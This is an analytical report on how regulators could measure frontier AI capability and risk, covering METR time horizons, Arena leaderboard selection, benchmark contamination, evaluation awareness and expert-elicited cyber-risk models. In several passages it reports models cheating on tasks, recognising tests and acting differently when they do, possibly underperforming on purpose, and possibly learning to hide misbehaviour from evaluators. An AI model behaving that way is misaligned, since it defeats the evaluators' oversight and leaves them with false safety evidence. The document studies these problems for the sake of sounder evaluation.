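METR published its newest measurements on 20 November 2026. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially,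 but models did worse where success required judgement. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

Open-ended tasks make the test more like real research but less repeatable. Software can check whether a program runs, but people have to judge whether a research idea is good, and another institute's staff might disagree with METR's. The values for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol predate the change, so a regulator shouldn't plot them on the same line as results from the new tasks.

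### The same model on two harnesses

METR's January update also changed the harness. On the original tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes with the old harness to 164 with the new one, while OpenAI o3's fell from 94 to 78. METR found statistically significant differences in task scores for only two of the five models it compared, and both did better with the old harness. On the enlarged task set, three models had nearly the same horizons with either harness.

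Regulators should use results from one common harness to rank models, but to assess danger they need each model's best result on any harness, because anyone planning an attack would use the best tools available. A shared standard would need to specify a common harness for comparisons, allow each developer a second run with its own, and publish both results. If a developer could report a single figure without naming the harness, it could choose whichever result suited it.

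### Epoch's Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score and can compare models that have not taken the same tests. The capability score that Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed for the EU needs results on the same four benchmarks from every model.

Nguyen and Fithian explain that the index, like the time horizon, draws on item response theory, the statistics behind many school examinations. In its basic form the model is

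predicted score = 1 ÷ [1 + e^(−a(C − D))],

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A computer estimates all three sets of numbers together from the published results. METR ties difficulty to human time, whereas Epoch infers it from how well AI models do.

Suppose that a = 1 for two benchmarks. Model A scores 50 percent on the first and 27 percent on the second, so the second is one unit harder. Model B has taken only the second and scores 73 percent, which puts it one unit above that benchmark's difficulty and two units above model A. The formula predicts that model B would score 88 percent on the first benchmark.

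This method handles change better than a fixed set of questions. Epoch can add a hard benchmark and drop an easy one, as long as enough models have scores on both. Easy benchmarks are still a problem, because at a = 1 a rise from 98 to 99 percent counts as much as a rise from 50 to 67, and a few errors in the answer key could produce that one-point rise.

The index also has no natural unit. Most ministers can picture a task that takes a professional 12 hours, but ten points on the index mean nothing without a list of other models' scores. Because the index combines all capabilities into one number, a model that is strong in biology and weak in programming can get the same score as one that is strong in programming and weak in biology, though a regulator would worry about them for different reasons.

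Nguyen and Fithian estimated each model's ability on an abstract scale, without converting it to hours. After rescaling, these estimates were almost identical to METR's horizons, which narrows the gap between the two metrics. Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons, which allow for the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, were further from METR's. METR may in effect be measuring general ability at software tasks and reporting it in hours.

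An index of this kind has already been used to track the pace of progress. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR spent almost three months examining Anthropic's internal data and reported in November 2026 that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae says Anthropic itself uses the index, while the blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, identifies it as Epoch's. Both could be right if Anthropic applies Epoch's method to its own results.

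Outsiders could not reproduce the figure because it includes models that Anthropic has not released. An earlier estimate without the newest of these models was 1.7. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR cautions that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check.

### Capability and risk

Both metrics measure what a model can do, but the harm it causes also depends on who can use it and what safeguards are in place. A model with a 12-hour horizon has that same horizon whether its developer keeps it in-house under close monitoring, sells access to identified customers behind filters, or publishes the weights so that anyone can run it and remove its safeguards.

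Ignoring safeguards is acceptable for a threshold that triggers scrutiny, because filters can fail and thieves can steal weights. OpenAI gave METR both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" one, presumably without the usual safeguards. But a regulator who ranked companies by time horizon would not distinguish those with strong safeguards from those with weak ones, and adding a safeguard would not improve a company's ranking.

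Low capability is better evidence that a model is safe than high capability is that it is dangerous. If a model can't complete a long cyberattack on its own, its safeguards against doing so hardly matter. This reasoning applies only to harms that require the model to work independently for a long time. An old image model whose task length can't be measured can still produce fake nudes, and a model that fails every eight-hour task can still give a dangerous answer in one sentence.

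METR mainly tested GPT-5.6 Sol's capability because it considers capability the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control for current models. It expects alignment, meaning whether a model's aims and conduct match its developers' intentions, to matter more as models improve. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks related to AI research but did not assess the model's alignment or its compliance with Anthropic's own risk thresholds.

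Observed behaviour is hard to add to a capability score. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating reassuring in one respect, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR would worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR says that traditional pre-release testing cannot settle whether such a model behaves better or hides its misbehaviour, because evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

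## How published AI scores are gamed

A published score can accurately record a test result and still mislead. A developer can test many versions of a model and publish only the best result. A model may also have seen the test questions during training, or behave differently when it recognises a test, and either can happen without the developer intending it. Cheating by the model during a task, which METR normally scores as failure, is easier to deal with because it often leaves traces in the record of the attempt.

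### The best of 27 attempts

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where people type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method also used to rate sports teams. If one model leads another by d points, its predicted share of the votes between them is

p = 1 ÷ [1 + 10^(−d/400)].

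A 20-point lead means winning about 53 percent of the votes, and a 100-point lead means 64 percent. Small differences can still decide the order. IT之家's *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026) reproduces the overall ranking for one week of October 2026, in which the first model led the second by 18 points and only 13 points separated the second from the tenth.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 2 million Arena contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. It found that Arena let some developers test unreleased variants anonymously and publish a score only for the version they preferred. It counted 27 private variants that Meta tested between January and March 2025, shortly before releasing Llama 4, and 10 that Google tested in the same period. It found none from academic laboratories.

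Singh and colleagues could not see how the private variants had scored, so they submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model under different names. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models in between. Arena replied that the difference is ordinary noise because the margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlap. That is correct, but a developer that can choose between two noisy scores will publish the higher one.

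If a developer submits 27 equally good variants and chance gives each score a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score will on average be 2.0 standard deviations, or 20 points, above the true value. In Arena's October ranking for programming, that would have lifted the tenth model to second place. A standard deviation of 10 points is realistic for a new model, since a model with 911 votes in that ranking had a margin of 20 points, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 10. The best of the 27 scores is also almost certain to be more than 10 points too high. Each score has an 84 percent chance of being less than 10 points too high, so the chance that all 27 are is 0.84^27, or about 1 percent.

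More votes make each score more precise and reduce the gain.

| Equally good variants tested | Average gain with about 900 votes each | Average gain with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | 5 |
| 10 | 15 | 8 |
| 27 | 20 | 11 |
| 50 | 22 | 12 |

Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which is close to what the table shows. The two sides therefore disagree less about luck than they appear to. Singh and colleagues claimed larger effects from a simulation, but they report its results inconsistently, giving about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena objects that the size of the effect depends entirely on how much variation the simulation assumes. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models Arena ranks.

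Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that variants can really differ in quality, and that helping a developer find the best one is part of a benchmark's purpose. If the true scores of the 27 variants also had a standard deviation of 10 points, the winner's published score would be about 28 points above the family's average, with half of that lead reflecting better quality and the rest luck.

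Even a real lead on Arena may show only that a model is good at winning votes. Meta's high-scoring entry in April 2025 was a version of Llama 4 customised to suit human preferences. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that Meta should have made this clearer. The ordinary version, which anyone choosing Llama 4 for its ranking would have got, did significantly worse, according to The Decoder's *Popular AI benchmark LMArena allegedly favors large providers, study claims*.

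### Registering every attempt

Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every result permanently and to limit each developer to, for example, three private variants at a time. Arena has adopted neither proposal. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw a variant before the test ends. But Arena now marks the score of a model tested this way as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version. To get a score at launch for a model that was available early on Arena, a developer must also confirm in writing that the public will get the identical model.

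Collecting new votes reduces the effect of luck on a model's Arena score. If a model gains a 20-point advantage by luck in its first 1,000 votes, adding 3,000 new votes reduces the expected advantage to 5 points. New votes don't help if the model was designed to please voters, because the new voters will like it too.

A developer that wanted to stay below a legal threshold would submit its lowest test result, much as banks shrink their balance sheets before the reporting date. If scores vary between tests with a standard deviation of 10 points, a model whose true score is 10 points above the threshold has a 16 percent chance of scoring below it in one test and a 99 percent chance of doing so at least once in 27 tests.

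An international standard could prevent this by requiring developers to register each attempt before they know the result, as medical researchers register clinical trials. The official score would come from a new test of the released version, regardless of earlier results. This would require one more test per model. Developers would also have to reveal something about their unreleased products, although the registrar could keep the entries confidential until release. Registration would not stop developers from practicing on public questions, because they can run those on their own computers as often as they like.

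### Questions the model has seen before

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, a model is given a description of a bug and the code as it was before a programmer fixed it, and must write a fix that passes tests it is not shown. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, and AI developers widely used it to show progress in programming.

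In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would no longer report results on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes one defect that makes scores too low and another that makes them too high.

Faulty tests make scores too low. OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, all of which its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 82 tasks, which is 59.4 percent of those audited and about 16 percent of the full 500. Most commonly, the hidden tests require a detail that the task description leaves out, such as a particular function name, so they reject repairs that work. OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks, so the 59.4 percent applies only to the difficult tasks it selected.

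Contamination, when a model has trained on the test's questions or answers, inflates scores. To look for it, OpenAI had GPT-5 question a version of its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash over up to 15 turns. For some tasks, each model reproduced the original repair or exact details of the task's wording. Gemini could do this from the task's identification number alone. The projects and their repairs are public, so this could happen without any developer deliberately training on the test.

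The two defects also interact, because a model that remembers the original repair can pass a test that is unfair to models that don't. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required an "edit_only" parameter that the description did not ask for, and the model's reasoning shows that it knew of the parameter from a later version of the software. The 31 tasks account for 6.2 percentage points of the score, about as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months (from 74.9 to 80.9 percent). OpenAI does not show that all 31 successes came from memory, so the figure only indicates how large the effect could be.

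### The price of new questions

Private questions are the usual remedy for contamination. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks models, doubled the weight of private material in its Intelligence Index to 40 percent in September and plans to increase it further. Anthropic's scores for Claude Opus 4.5 on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, remained usable despite contamination because they came from a semi-private set on which the company had not trained the model. The model's *System Card* (2025) first stated that Anthropic had trained it only on the public training questions, but the company later corrected this because the training had also included the public test questions.

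New questions take a lot of expert work to check. To build SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 candidate tasks, and at least 82 faulty tasks still got through. OpenAI then recommended another set, SWE-bench Pro, but later estimated that about 30 percent of those tasks were broken too. Keeping the questions secret would make such faults harder to find.

Rewording old questions takes less work than writing new ones. In a programming task, renaming the functions would stop a model from passing by repeating a memorised fix word for word, but a model that remembered how the fix worked could still pass. Rewording can also change what a question measures, as it did for about one in six of the reworded questions that Emmerson and colleagues checked for the Systemic Risk Index.

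A tester can also estimate how much contamination matters by giving a model old public questions and new secret ones of equal difficulty. Suppose it answers 81 percent of the old questions correctly and 70 percent of the new ones. With 500 questions in each set, the standard error of the difference is 2.7 points, so the 11-point gap is very unlikely to be chance. With 100 in each set, it is 6 points, and chance could explain the gap. Making the two sets equally hard is difficult. A tester can check this with models that finished training before either set existed, since they should do equally well on both.

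### Models that recognise a test

A model may recognize a question as a test even if the question is new and secret. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models distinguish tests from real use. The team, which included two researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute, collected 746 records of conversations and programming sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which were which. They scored each model by AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real case. The models scored between 76 and 89 percent, while guessing would give 50 percent. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones.

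Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper limit because they asked the models directly. Models also sometimes bring up evaluation in their reasoning without being asked. Li and colleagues cite Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and found Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoning about evaluation in up to a third of its runs in some tests. They also cite Anthropic's finding that such remarks by Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20 to 80 percent during training. These rates come from different tests, so they do not form a trend.

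In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 remarked significantly more often than earlier models that it was being tested. Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5's awareness of tests as significant and not always put into words, so counting remarks shows only the minimum number of times a model recognized a test.

Recognizing a test distorts a model's score only if it changes what the model does. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark of AI models that control simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of the hazardous episodes in which its reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39 percent of the others. Two other open-weight models also acted unsafely less often when their reasoning mentioned a test. But the study found no systematic influence on outcomes, and the danger may have been more obvious in the episodes where the models mentioned a test. In one episode,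 a model reasoned that refusing might be the correct response in a simulated test, but carried out the hazardous instruction anyway.

Experiments that alter a model's internal signals are more convincing. Li and colleagues review several in which researchers strengthened or suppressed the signals associated with recognising a test, and the models' safety-related behaviour changed. Recognising a test can therefore change how a model behaves, though the size of the effect depends on the model and the test.

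To see what is at stake, suppose that recognition caused the whole difference in the robot study. If a model recognised 80 percent of its tests, its measured rate of unsafe behaviour would be

0.8 × 24 + 0.2 × 39 = 27 percent.

In real use, where the model had no reason to suspect a test, the rate would be 39 percent, so an evaluator would have underestimated it by 12 percentage points. An evaluator could also overestimate the rate, because a model may behave worse if it concludes that nothing in a simulation has consequences. In a capability test, a model might deliberately underperform.

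*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, concludes that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured. At a minimum, a standard should distinguish a model's ability to recognise a test from any resulting change in its behaviour.

### More realistic tests

One remedy is to make tests look like ordinary use, for example by taking a real conversation, removing the last answer and having the new model write it. Li and colleagues found that this still leaves some clues that it is a test, because the earlier answers carry the style of the model that wrote them. Replacing up to nine messages made little difference. Real conversations also contain private information, and few of them involve the rare dangers that regulators most want to test for.

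An easier step is to publish a recognition rate beside each score, as Li and colleagues recommend. If a model recognises almost every item as a test, a good result is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. In October 2025, Anthropic withheld the full results of Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios involving blackmail and attempted murder because the model had often recognised them as tests (explanation quoted in Willison, 2025). A standard should not reward low recognition rates, though, because a developer could lower the rate by training its model not to mention tests. The model would still recognise them, and this would be harder to detect.

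A model's internal signals are harder to suppress than its remarks, but reading them requires access to the weights. An outside institute has that access only if the developer publishes the weights or gives the institute special permission.

### Independent testers and penalties

An independent tester can help with all three problems by recording every attempt, keeping the questions and designing a setting the developer has not seen. But it still depends on the developer for access. When outside organisations tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the company's safeguards interfered with their results, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. On about 8 percent of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's index, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Another tester, Vals AI, had nearly all its biology and cybersecurity questions refused. It published one set of scores that included the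 older model's answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure.

Neither score measures what the model could do without its safeguards, so a standard that covers dangerous capabilities would have to require that testers get a version with the safeguards removed. Testers would have to protect that version from theft, so only a few well-equipped institutes could do the work.

Penalties for misreporting do little by themselves, because selective submission and accidental contamination involve no false report. They become useful once a developer has to sign a declaration of how many versions it tested, what it knows about test questions in its training data, and whether the tested model is the one it released. Arena's written confirmation, backed by removal from the ranking, is a small example. An international body could also remove a score, but only a national authority could impose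 a fine or demand the training records that would prove a declaration false. The rules should be lenient when a developer promptly corrects a mistake. Anthropic disclosed its mistake about the puzzle questions on its own, and a heavy automatic fine would encourage developers to hide such mistakes.

### Custody of secret questions

Whoever holds the secret questions can leak them to a favoured developer, and whoever pays for a test may also expect to see it. According to ZDNet Korea's *AI 평가의 역설...기술 발전 아닌 '관심 끌기' 경쟁으로 변질됐다*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems for FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and had access to all the questions and answers except a reserved set. Access does not prove that OpenAI trained on the problems, so the article goes too far in calling this obvious cheating. But a government that distrusted the United States would be unlikely to accept a score obtained under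 those conditions.

A single neutral institute would be the cheapest custodian of the test questions, but the American and Chinese governments would both have to trust its staff, and one leak would spoil the test. The questions could be encrypted and the key divided among five governments, so that any three could unlock them together. This would prevent any one government from reading the questions early, but the questions would still be exposed during the test, because the computer that runs it has to decrypt them.

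It would be better for each government's institute to write and keep its own set, following a common specification, and for every model to take all of them. A government could then rely on its own set even if it suspected the others. A leak might also show up in the results. Suppose that a model from country A scores 80 percent on A's questions and 68 percent on B's, while foreign models average 70 and 67. The suspicious excess is

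(80 − 68) − (70 − 67) = 9 points.

With 200 questions in each set, the model's own 12-point difference has a standard error of more than 4 points. An excess of 9 points would therefore justify an investigation but would not prove a leak. The model might also just be better at its home country's language.

Before each round, the institutes could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of their questions, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. Once the institutes retired and published the questions, anyone could use the code to confirm that no institute had swapped them after seeing the results.

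Choosing where to run the test is also a problem, because a developer could record the questions on its own servers and a foreign institute could copy the model's weights on its computers. Both sides could run the test on a separate machine that they inspect and then erase afterwards. Alternatively, the institutes could accept that a question is no longer secret once a developer's server has received it. Five institutes that each used 200 new questions every quarter would then need 4,000 questions a year, and 12,000 reviews if three people reviewed each question, as for SWE-bench Verified.

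Institutes can't publish questions about biological weapons even after retiring them, because some of the questions would help an attacker. Governments are also unlikely to show such questions to rivals. Each institute would probably have to keep these questions secret permanently and share only the results, so other governments would have no direct way to check the score.

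## Estimates of expected harm

A well-guarded test can show that a model can break into a company's network. To estimate how much damage would follow, a government also needs to know how many criminals would use the model and how well their victims are protected. Some researchers therefore propose estimating the harm itself. They define risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. This definition comes from ISO/IEC Guide 51, a product safety standard, and *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) applies it to AI. Multiplying the two gives the expected harm. For example, a 1 percent chance each year of losing $1 billion is an expected harm of $10 million a year.

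### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

Other dangerous industries already have legal limits of this kind. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes two examples. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Britain's nuclear regulator considers a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year, and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between an upper and a lower limit like these, operators in many industries must keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

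Engineers calculate the aviation figure from the failure rates of parts, because a billion flight-hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flight, too long to observe in one aircraft. Nuclear regulators also rely on judgement where data are thin. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) points out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses expert elicitation, the structured collection of experts' estimates, to assess power plants. AI researchers who do the same are following an established practice, but they have worse data. Valves fail often enough for engineers to measure the rate, and they don't adapt to new safeguards as criminals do.

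The older limits also specify a unit of exposure, such as a flight-hour or a plant-year. The EU's AI Act does not specify one, according to *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026). "Probability" could mean the chance that one conversation with a chatbot causes harm, or the chance that any conversation does so during the year. If one conversation in 100 million leads a user to self-harm and there are a billion conversations a year, the risk per conversation looks negligible, but about ten people a year come to harm. An international standard should use the yearly figure for a stated population, because the figure per conversation would stay the same however many people used the chatbot.

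### From an attack to a sum of money

The most detailed attempt to estimate expected harm from AI comes from SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. These range from an amateur redirecting a company's invoice payments to a state spying on defence firms, and include infrastructure sabotage and ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment.

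Each model has four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a successful attempt causes. To estimate the chance of success, Murray and colleagues break the attack into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. An attack succeeds only if every step does. In the model of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms, gaining administrator rights succeeds 70 percent of the time, spreading through the network 65 percent, and locking the data 80 percent. The chance that all three succeed is 0.70 × 0.65 × 0.80 = 36 percent, and including the remaining steps lowers it to 6.4 percent.

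The first calculation assumes that attackers get no useful help from AI. The low and high values in the table are the 5th and 95th percentiles.

| Factor | Low | Most likely | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Average ransom per successful attack | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $0.3m | $0.65m | $1.5m |

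With the damage per attack rounded to $0.8 million, the expected harm is

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8m = $102 million a year.

Some of these inputs depend on a long chain of assumptions. Murray and colleagues arrived at ten groups by starting with about 700 affiliates, criminals who use ransomware supplied by others. They assumed that 200 of these are teams of about ten people, that 40 percent of the teams attack firms of this size, that 40 percent of those both steal and lock data, and that 29 percent of the teams still left break in through software flaws.

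Cybersecurity experts then estimated how AI would change each factor, assuming that attackers had an AI system able to solve a particular benchmark task and all the easier ones. The tasks came from Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. This links the estimates to something a laboratory can measure, but the link is weak for some factors. For example, neither benchmark tests negotiation, so the experts had to estimate the AI's effect on ransom payments from its results on puzzles that include cryptography.

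Nine of the 43 experts the team approached completed this exercise for the ransomware model. Each expert made 50 estimates, giving a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence for every one. The experts then discussed their answers and made a second round of estimates. Repeating this for the other eight models would have taken too much time and money, so Murray and colleagues instead used five simulated experts, each of them Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a different professional persona. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

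A computer combined the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. It picked an expert at random, drew a value for each factor from that expert's range, multiplied the values and repeated the process many times. The simulated experts produced these results for ransomware attacks on smaller firms:

| AI available to the attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best of October 2025 | $8.8m | $103m | $1.75bn |
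| Able to solve the hardest benchmark tasks | $30m | $196m | $2.9bn |

The top of the first range is about 200 times the bottom. The most likely value is almost the same as the $102 million baseline, but AI may still have added to the expected harm. The baseline just multiplies best guesses together, and the average of such a lopsided range is well above its most likely value.

In seven of the nine models, expected harm was higher with the AI of October 2025 than without AI, with the largest increase for amateur phishing. Expected harm fell in the other two, which cover state espionage and ransomware attacks on large firms. One reason in the simulated experts' responses was that current tools might hinder skilled attackers. Their ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same. A regulator could not defend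 a figure that falls because the estimates are more certain. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers and consider the models more useful for comparing attacks and setting priorities.

### A worked example

Suppose that criminals attempt 100 attacks a year on power companies, 2 percent succeed, and each success causes $50 million of damage. The expected harm is $100 million a year. A new AI model then raises the success rate to 3 percent, so the added harm is

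100 × (0.03 − 0.02) × $50m = $50 million a year.

All three inputs are guesses. If the number of attempts, the added success and the damage could each be three times higher or lower, the extremes are

33.3 × 0.0033 × $16.7m ≈ $1.9 million

300 × 0.03 × $150m = $1.35 billion.

The higher figure is 729 times the lower one. If the errors are independent, however, all three guesses are unlikely to be that wrong in the same direction. If each threefold range also has a 90 percent chance of containing the true value, and the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 90 percent range for the added harm is $7.5 million to $335 million. It would be wider if an expert who overestimates the number of attacks also tends to overestimate their success. This is why SaferAI's simulation takes all the factors in each draw from the same expert.

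Uncertainty also raises the average, because tripling the harm adds more dollars than cutting it to a third removes. In this example the mean is about $98 million, almost twice the best guess. If a law limited added harm to $75 million a year, the model would pass on the best guess and fail on the mean, so the law would have to specify which to use. The law could also limit the probability that harm exceeds a set amount within a set time, an output that *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes as useful for decisions. In this example, the added harm has about a 27 percent chance of exceeding $100 million a year.

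If the new model also raised the number of attempts to 150, the expected harm would be $225 million and the added harm $125 million. Either change alone would add only $50 million, so an evaluator who considered each ability separately and summed the results would underestimate the added harm by $25 million.

Unlike a time horizon or a compute total, an estimate of harm can also reflect a developer's safeguards. If a filter blocked the model's help in four-fifths of attempts, the added harm would fall from $50 million to $10 million. Murray and colleagues left out this factor because they think determined attackers can currently get around most filters.

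### Thresholds stated as risk

Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) define a risk threshold as a limit on how much estimated risk is acceptable. For example, a threshold might cap the increase, in percentage points, in the likelihood that criminals use an AI system to cause a given amount of damage. Their main argument is that such a limit applies directly to what the public cares about, while a limit on compute or capability can apply to harmless models.

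A limit in a common unit also makes it easier to treat different dangers alike. A company that sets one capability threshold for hacking and another for persuasion may unknowingly accept much more risk from one than from the other. Setting the limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide that a risk is acceptable only after seeing the estimate. A risk threshold also lets developers choose their own safety measures, which is sensible while the technology is changing so fast.

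Koessler and colleagues want risk estimates to inform decisions without determining them, because the estimates are still highly unreliable. They recommend that a company define a risk threshold, use it to help set capability thresholds, and base its decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. US nuclear regulators use their safety goals in a similar way, to judge whether plants need new general requirements.

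Suppose a regulator limits the added harm in the power-company example to $100 million a year, and experts estimate the attackers' success rate with models that pass each of four levels of a hacking test.

| Highest level passed | Attackers' success rate | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | None |
| 2 | 2.5% | $25m |
| 3 | 3.0% | $50m |
| 4 | 5.0% | $150m |

The regulator would set the capability threshold at level 4. Any developer whose model passed that level would have to add safeguards, and another institute could repeat the test without making guesses about criminals. The guesses still affect where the threshold is. If each attack really costs $150 million, a level 3 model already adds $150 million a year, and the threshold is one level too high. But the strongest reason to use the estimates indirectly is that the regulator has to defend its guesses only when it sets or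 revises the threshold, and can do so in public, instead of arguing with every developer over every model.

Without estimates of likelihood, a capability threshold can also be too strict. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly considered whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, and paid less attention to how likely that was. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose using Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked probabilities, to help with decisions about thresholds. SaferAI's models also use Bayesian networks.

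### Disagreement among experts

SaferAI's nine human experts disagreed much more about how AI affects quantities, such as the number of attackers and the amount of damage, than about how it affects the chance of success at each step. This is partly because a probability cannot exceed 100 percent. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark task became harder, so the estimates are least reliable for the advanced models that regulators most need to plan for.

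The experts' stated uncertainty was not very informative either. They did not consistently give wider ranges when their answers were further from the group's. The correlation between the two averaged only 0.38, and for one expert it was 0.08. One expert gave an estimate three times lower than the baseline, apparently having ignored it, and another gave identical answers for every level of difficulty.

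On average, the simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6 percent of the human experts', but their estimates of quantities were up to 70 percent lower. The human experts estimated a much larger increase in total harm, in some cases more than ten times as large. Whether a model stays below a legal limit could therefore depend on whether human or simulated experts make the estimates.

SaferAI responds that numbers help experts find exactly where they disagree. Two people may both call a risk "serious" when one has $10 million in mind and the other $1 billion. If they each estimate the four factors, they may discover that they differ only on the number of attackers, which someone can then investigate. This helps research, but it doesn't give a regulator an agreed figure in the meantime.

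Agreement about a risk would not settle how to reduce it. In a survey for GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, experts estimated the damage from programs that spread by themselves from one computer to another. Their median probability of at least one attack in 2026 costing $10 billion or more roughly tripled when they assumed that the relevant AI capability was widely available. They still disagreed about which release and safeguard policies would reduce the risk most. GovAI warns that the sample was small.

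Breaking an estimate of harm into steps may not make it more accurate. In a discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, one commenter asked whether the method was more accurate than simply asking experts for the annual total. He also suggested that attacks might multiply once they became very profitable, and that defenders would spend more as their losses grew. Krys, a SaferAI researcher, agreed that the models were static and that this was probably their biggest drawback for now, but doubted that asking for the total would work better. Researchers could test this by asking one group of experts for the total and another for the steps, using past attacks whose cost is known but which the experts have not studied.

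### Harms without a price

SaferAI expresses all harm in dollars for simplicity, although cyberattacks can also injure or kill people. Suppose an attack on a hospital costs $5 million to repair and causes delays in treatment that kill two patients. The harm is $5 million if only the repair counts, $7 million if each life is valued at $1 million, and $25 million if each is valued at $10 million. Governments use very different values for a life, so choosing one for an international standard would mean making an ethical decision for all of them.

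The British nuclear limit avoids this problem by counting deaths. An AI standard could set separate limits for deaths and for economic damage, though it would lose some of the benefit of a common unit. Neither unit works for a manipulated election or a violation of privacy. Koessler and colleagues allow severity to be an event or a category described in words, so a regulator could limit the probability of such an event without putting a monetary value on it.

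Expected harm also treats a certain loss of $100 million and a 1 percent chance of losing $10 billion as equal, even though a society that could recover from the first every year might not recover from the second. Many regulators therefore set several limits, allowing a lower probability for accidents that kill more people. Murray and colleagues say their method handles such extreme losses poorly because experts find it hard to allow for rare disasters when they estimate an average. They suggest modelling extreme losses separately.

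### False precision

A numerical risk score may be only a rating, not a measurement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviews a developer's framework that gives each hazard a score from 1 to 64 by multiplying ratings for likelihood, severity and observability. The reviewers could not tell how the developer arrived at the ratings. A hazard that scores 32 is not necessarily twice as bad as one that scores 16 unless the ratings are proportional to real probabilities and losses.

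*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), SaferAI's companion paper, argues that vague wording is worse than numerical estimates. A forecast that AI will "significantly" increase attacks is hard to prove wrong, while a numerical range can turn out to be too narrow or in the wrong place. That is a good reason to publish numbers, but a regulator has to act before events have tested them, so it should publish the whole range and avoid decisions that depend on small differences within it.

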